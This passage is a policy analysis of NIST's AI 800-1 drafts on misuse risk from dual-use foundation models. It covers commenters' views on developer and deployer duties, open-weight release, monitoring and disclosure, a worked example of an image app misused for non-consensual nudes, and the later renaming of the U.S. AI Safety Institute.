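SIIA also worried that legislators might make voluntary practices binding, and cited Colorado's AI law, which the state has since replaced. Under Objective 5, each company can set its own risk tolerance, but SIIA predicted that people would expect companies to eliminate the possibility of harm. The institute had written that its practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. Still, the concern about legal effects was reasonable, as Texas later gave the Profile some legal weight.

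Other commenters also saw a lack of settled methods but drew a different conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported body working on the safety of the most advanced models, agreed that the science was immature, but welcomed the draft and wanted the practices to evolve as knowledge improved. Schuett and colleagues argued that because there were no best practices for estimating risk, developers would benefit from more suggestions, such as whether estimates should be numerical and who should make them. That seems the better response for the practices that require foresight, because a rough list of threats is more useful than none, provided that the company is open about how rough it is. SIIA's label would help with that. The institute already described its objectives, but not its practices, as "aspirational" outcomes.

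### Is the developer the right company?

Several groups objected to the division of labour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the draft placed "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers and left out others in the lifecycle. SIIA contrasted the draft with the Profile, which covers the whole lifecycle. The AI Alliance gave the example of a model that summarises text. Summarising a restaurant's lunch menu carries a different risk from summarising a terrorist organisation's threats, and the developer cannot anticipate every such use. The alliance proposed that NIST either cover everyone in the value chain or limit AI 800-1 to the risks developers are uniquely placed to reduce.

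The example is persuasive about ordinary uses, where a deployer has chosen the task and can check the results, but less so about deliberate misuse. A criminal gang with direct access to a model has no responsible deployer between it and the developer. Most deployers also couldn't test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since even the companies that train models may lack the experts to do so.

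Schuett and colleagues agreed that the focus should stay on developers, but wanted them to do more about downstream risks. They proposed that developers set up two-way channels for sharing information on misuse and incidents, and consider whether to restrict how others can modify their models. Downstream developers would consider which practices apply to them. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, supported the draft but asked for similar guidance for other organisations in the supply chain, arguing that developers are not best placed to reduce every type of risk.

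CDT and Data & Society said deployers need developers to warn them about how fragile the safeguards are. They cited research showing that fine-tuning can undo safeguards even when the new data looks harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could unintentionally make the model easier to misuse. The groups also pointed out that a developer's risk assessments often fail to predict the risks of the finished application. They asked the institute to explain how developers should communicate both problems.

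### What the developer can see after release

BSA (2024), whose members include the model developer OpenAI, focused on Practice 6.1, which has developers monitor their distribution channels for misuse. BSA argued that what a developer can see depends on how it supplies the model. Developers often supply models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

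| How customers get the model | What the initial developer can see, according to BSA |
|---|---|
| Through an API | Some of the model's operation, but perhaps not the context of use |
| Inside another company's online software | Less, and typically not who that company's customers are |
| Installed on the customer's own computers | Nothing about its use after delivery |
| As an open-source release | Nothing about its use, nor who has adopted it |

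Under Practice 6.1, developers also ask distributors to monitor for misuse and report back. BSA replied that contracts and privacy policies often prevent software providers from looking at their customers' data, and that several companies may stand between the developer and the deployer. It wanted the institute to recognise that deployers may be better placed to monitor.

Stanford HAI took nearly the opposite view from BSA on models supplied through an API. It judged that developers who monitor their APIs are best positioned to understand how people use their models, and that they should publish aggregate information about that use. The two positions can both be right, because a deployer knows the purpose of a request, while a developer can compare many customers. But BSA's solution fails when the customer is the one misusing the model, because the customer would then be monitoring itself.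 The draft had called for monitoring only "where possible".

BSA also preferred internal testing to giving outside experts open-ended access, which could expose proprietary technology or create new vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, called it essential to consult specialists such as virologists with laboratory experience. The forum has the stronger case on biological threats, where BSA itself accepted that developers might want outside experts on red teams.

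### Stronger tests and thresholds

The GovAI researchers' most substantial proposal concerned the decision to release a model. Under AI 800-1, a company compares its estimate of the risk with a threshold for the probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues considered these estimates too unreliable to settle the decision. They recommended capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate. For example, the company could test whether the model can guide a novice through a complete break-in, rather than rely on an estimate of the probability that a gang will attack a hospital. If the model can do this, the company would release it only with the safeguards specified in advance. Risk thresholds would still help the company decide where to set the capability thresholds.

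They also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific setting. Downstream developers would learn from the safety case when that argument no longer holds, for example after certain modifications. Developers of less capable models would follow lighter versions of the practices. These are good ideas for known dangers, but developers cannot apply a capability threshold to a capability that nobody thought to test.

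Stanford HAI cited a study in which changing a prompt's format altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and noted that people sometimes discover ways to improve a model's performance only after its release. A test result should therefore count as a lower bound on what the model can do. Stanford HAI recommended that developers keep repeating their work on threat profiles, capabilities and safeguards after release.

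Outsiders can check such work only if developers disclose enough of it. Stanford HAI reported that only three of 14 major developers ran evaluations for intentional harm that others could reproduce, and it asked for disclosure of details such as prompts, data and code. The Frontier Model Forum warned that too much disclosure could help attackers or let test questions leak into future training data. It suggested publishing some prompts and withholding the rest. Stanford HAI also accepted partial release.

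### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the trained parameters that define it, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot see how people use their copies or take the copies back. The AI Alliance therefore argued that Objectives 5 and 6, which included recommendations to monitor use and withdraw access, were inconsistent with the nature of open models. SIIA said Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for the developer of an open model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that businesses deploying AI would lose access to the best open models.

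These objections overstate what the institute asked for. For models whose weights are widely available, it suggests in Practice 6.1 that developers consider other ways to look for patterns of malicious behaviour. In Practice 6.2, it asks them to plan how any misuse they identify will inform their future models. Neither practice involves recalling the weights. The real difficulty is with Objective 5, because a company that releases the weights has to get its forecast right beforehand, while one that hosts its model can correct a mistaken forecast by blocking users or adding safeguards.

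Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that open models help research and outside oversight, but noted that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot keep terrorists from using the models. They recommended that developers consider alternatives to open release, assess highly capable models more extensively before releasing them, and not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones. Stanford HAI wanted the institute to affirm that its guidance should not deter open release without evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of existing tools.

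The AI Alliance proposed duties that an open developer could carry out. Before release, the developer would red-team the model and fine-tune it for safety. It would also give deployers user guides and safety tools, collect reports of harmful outputs and pay people who find vulnerabilities. CDT and Data & Society cited Meta's and Google's toolkits for their open models as good examples. Such tools help a hospital protect its own system, but they don't stop a gang that has downloaded the same weights from misusing them. The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft, published in January 2025.

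## The second misuse draft of January 2025 and what followed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025. This draft still gives most of the work to the initial developer, but it adds suggested steps for the organisations that host, adapt, distribute and use a model. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* also lists new appendices on measuring misuse risk and on chemical, biological and cyber threats.

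### How a developer now judges risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Under the first draft, developers already compared a model with an attacker's other options. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute limits the whole document to marginal risk, which SIIA had suggested as a way to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones. The baseline in Practice 1.3 includes existing models and other digital tools.

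This is sensible for a single release, because holding back a model does little good if a criminal gang can get the same help elsewhere. But the baseline changes over time. If several models can already find the software flaws the gang needs, each later developer can accurately report a low marginal risk. The institute tells developers to update their estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable, but it does not explain how to count a harm to which many models each contribute a little.

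Under the new Practice 1.1, developers start with "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities. They find out how often people misuse these models, how much the models help with harmful tasks and how well the safeguards work before writing their threat profiles. They therefore rely less on imagination to foresee misuse than they did under the first draft. A developer could still miss a misuse that nobody has tried before, and it can learn about misuse of a competitor's model only if someone reports it.

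Practice 2.1 changed the most. In the first draft, the developer decided what level of risk was unacceptable for each threat profile. In the second, the developer matches each worrying capability with mitigations and gives evidence that the mitigations are adequate. This is closer to what the GovAI researchers had proposed, although the institute does not ask for fixed capability thresholds.

The Center for AI Policy had specifically praised the first draft's risk thresholds. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before they measure anything. Otherwise, a company could see its test results and then choose a limit that its model passes. Some advance commitment remains in Practice 2.2, under which the company records what it will do if its mitigations prove inadequate. The center's recommendation is still good, and a company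 could follow it by setting capability thresholds.

The institute also made the guidance easier for open-model developers to apply. Practices can vary with a developer's size and resources, and protecting the model from theft is now an objective only "if necessary". Developers that publish their weights should have a way to hear about misuse, and should work with hosting platforms to deal with versions altered for harmful purposes. The institute suggests they consider offering a model through an API before releasing the weights, while they can still withdraw it. Developers could learn a good deal about ordinary misuse this way, but less about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

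### Eight groups of actors

A new section 3 describes eight groups that can help to manage misuse risk alongside the initial developer.

| Group | What the institute suggests |
|---|---|
| Compute providers, such as cloud companies | Protect model weights, in proportion to the misuse risk |
| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service that reduce misuse, and monitor for it |
| Downstream model adapters, application developers and deployers | Start from the initial developer's information and manage the risks of their own deployment |
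| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms of service, apply safeguards, and monitor for misuse |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Assess models and help to define standards |
| Academics and external researchers | Develop safeguards and better ways to measure risk |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and share information |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models |

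The initial developer still leads because it knows most about the model's design and basic capabilities and controls how the model first becomes available. But in many cases, the U.S. AI Safety Institute expects that developers "may share responsibility with downstream actors". The 2023 framework has similar wording, but this time NIST describes what each group could do.

Downstream developers and deployers inherit misuse risks from the model and can change them through their choice of safeguards, users and setting. The institute directs them mainly to Objective 5, on safeguards and the decision to release, and Objective 6, on monitoring and response. It suggests they review the other objectives "if necessary". But under Practice 5.2, a company estimates its remaining risk from the measurements made under Objective 4, so a downstream company that does not run its own tests needs the developer's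 results.

### If the developer does not share what it knows

Three practices cover how the companies share information. Under Practice 7.1, the initial developer publishes regular transparency reports, which include the steps that downstream developers and deployers should take to manage misuse. Under Practice 7.2, it shares more detailed information, including threat profiles, with other organisations in the supply chain "as appropriate". Under Practice 6.1, the developer asks its distribution channels to monitor for misuse and report back on that monitoring.

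All three are voluntary, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute does not say what a company should do if another won't cooperate. It does not suggest that an app maker avoid a model whose developer discloses too little, or that a developer stop supplying a distributor that refuses to report. The developer may also withhold details because they could help attackers, the reason the Frontier Model Forum had given.

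How much this matters depends on the misuse. An app maker can find out fairly easily whether an image model will produce nudity. But a downstream company cannot test for some dangers itself, such as help with biological weapons, and has little evidence about them without the developer's test results. It can ask for those results in a contract if it has the bargaining power. Colorado's disclosure duties would rarely help, because they cover only tools for important decisions about people.

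Commenters wanted the institute to be more precise about documentation. The Center for AI Policy asked it to clarify which documents companies should share beyond their public reports. CDT warned that vague documentation can easily fail to serve its purpose. It wanted the institute to explain what each document is for, and it wanted developers to consult the people who will use the documents when writing them. CDT also suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for documenting how developers manage misuse.

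The same disagreement returned later in 2025, when NIST outlined a possible standard for documenting datasets and models. BSA (2025) asked for a tiered approach to transparency and more protection for proprietary information. CDT wanted clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. These requests are compatible, since a developer could give an app maker confidential test results under contract and give the public a summary. But tiers would not help an app maker that received only the summary.

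### An image-editing app

Suppose a small company makes a photo-retouching app using an image model that another company trained. Some users discover that they can upload a picture of an adult colleague or former partner and get back a realistic nude, without that person's consent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms AI 800-1 covers, but only if the model meets the definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the size requirement. It acknowledges that people can also misuse smaller models, but leaves those to other guidance. The model in this example is large enough.

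The initial developer should have anticipated this, because people have misused earlier image models in the same way. Under Practice 1.2, it would write a threat profile that covers the chain of tasks from obtaining a photograph to spreading the result. CDT again wanted developers to consult social scientists, who can study which kinds of intimate imagery are most common and how people make and circulate it. The developer could then remove known abusive images from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, and add a classifier (a second program that checks requests or results) to block what gets through.

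The institute notes that testing these safeguards by making intimate images of real people may be unethical, so the developer would need a safe substitute, such as pictures of invented people. The developer should also test the model inside a finished product. In its transparency report, it would tell app makers what they need to do, perhaps to leave the classifier on and report abuse back to the developer.

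If the app maker downloaded the model from a hosting platform, the platform can also prohibit abusive uses in its terms of service, look for evidence of misuse and report it. It can work with the developer to deal with altered copies of the model released for making such images.

The app maker starts from whatever the model's developer has disclosed and adds safeguards that suit its own product. A retouching app has little need to produce nudity from an uploaded photograph, so its maker could block this entirely. The developer might not want to block it for all customers, since some may illustrate medical textbooks. The app maker can also release the app to a small group first, monitor for misuse while protecting users' privacy, and plan how to respond when someone reports an image. Under Practice 5.3, it should consider delaying the release if it cannot manage the risk adequately.

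The app store can prohibit such uses in its terms of service, watch for apps that break those terms and report what it finds. The institute suggests that a social network where people post the images also share information, even though it does not distribute the app. Users and members of the public can report an image to the police, an incident database or any company in the chain.

These reports are important, although they come last in the list. A classifier can recognise nudity, but neither the developer nor the app maker can tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented. The person depicted knows whether she consented, but she may not know which app produced the image, let alone which model the app uses. Her complaint will reach the developer only if the app maker passes it on.

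The app maker may never have imagined this use, while the developer could have predicted it from the history of other models. That is a good reason for the institute to have the developer tell downstream companies what to guard against. It is less clear who should act first once the abuse starts, because the institute suggests responses for both companies but does not rank them.

### The comments of March 2025

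CDT called the second draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed its recommendations for organisations other than developers. CDT's main concern about monitoring was privacy, because people often type highly sensitive information into these systems. It argued that looking for misuse does not justify reading users' conversations indiscriminately, and recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information. These techniques can reveal a common type of abuse, but on their own they would be less useful for stopping a particular user, so an app maker would probably still need a way to investigate individual complaints.

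The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that AI agents, which act with less human direction, will "blur the lines of liability" because the link between what the deployer intended and what happens grows weaker as agents respond to each other. It proposed a Practice 6.6, under which companies would study which misuses they caught, which they missed and why safeguards failed, and share the lessons along the supply chain. This would have been a useful addition, since a downstream company needs to know which safeguards have failed as well as which ones the developer has installed.

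The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) concentrated on biological risks and did not address the division between developers and deployers. The center expected accidents by well-intentioned users to account for a significant share of harm, such as when a model gives a researcher instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. It asked the institute to give such accidents more prominence than a single sentence in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse. It also proposed experiments in which groups of people use versions of a model with different safeguards, to find out which ones reduce risk.

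Industry had already obtained some of what it wanted, including suggestions for the rest of the value chain. But TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the misuse guidance "falls short in clarifying these responsibilities" between developers, deployers and users. Its statement is undated and does not specify a draft, so the criticism may concern the 2024 version. It applies only partly to the second draft, because the eight groups now have distinct roles, but the institute does not explain what should happen when two of them could both act and neither does.

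### From the second draft to December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum, so the order was not the draft's only basis. NIST continued to invite comments until 15 March. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

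AI 800-1 appears to have remained a draft. Companies can use it in much the same way as a final version, which would also have been voluntary. But a customer or a court has less reason to treat a draft as the accepted standard.

In March 2026, CAISI returned to the subject of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They found that organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and they listed "Who Monitors?" among the open questions. The second draft of AI 800-1 had suggested that developers monitor their distribution channels and ask distributors to do the same, but fourteen months later NIST's own staff were treating the matter as unsettled. AI 800-4 records problems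 and does not assign duties, so it leaves the earlier suggestions unchanged.

CAISI also tested models in 2026, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST. Such tests, when published, can help a downstream company if a developer discloses little. By November, however, the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

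By then, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the White House science and cyber directors.

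On 24 November CAISSI announced a new draft in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and requested comments on it. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system's help, so measuring it is one way to estimate marginal risk. Judging by its number, SP 2400-801, the draft may replace AI 800-1 in NIST's series. A bulletin from NIST (2026) shows that the new edition of its report on attacks against AI systems, formerly AI 100-2, is numbered SP 2400-102, and AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801 on the same pattern. But NIST calls the uplift document an initial draft, and its title mentions only evaluation, which is a small part of what AI 800-1 recommends to developers and others. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

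The White House has its own voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. It finalised the text in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News, so companies that build on those models could not yet tell how it would affect them.

The two older documents remain in use. NIST is updating the AI Risk Management Framework, but its notice gives no date and does not mention the Generative AI Profile. NIST modified its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the renaming order. The page still lists the framework under its original name, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The Generative AI Profile could also need changes, because NIST arranged the Profile's suggested actions under the framework's subcategories. Any new version of the Profile would have legal effects in Texas, where the safe harbour refers to the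 most recent version.
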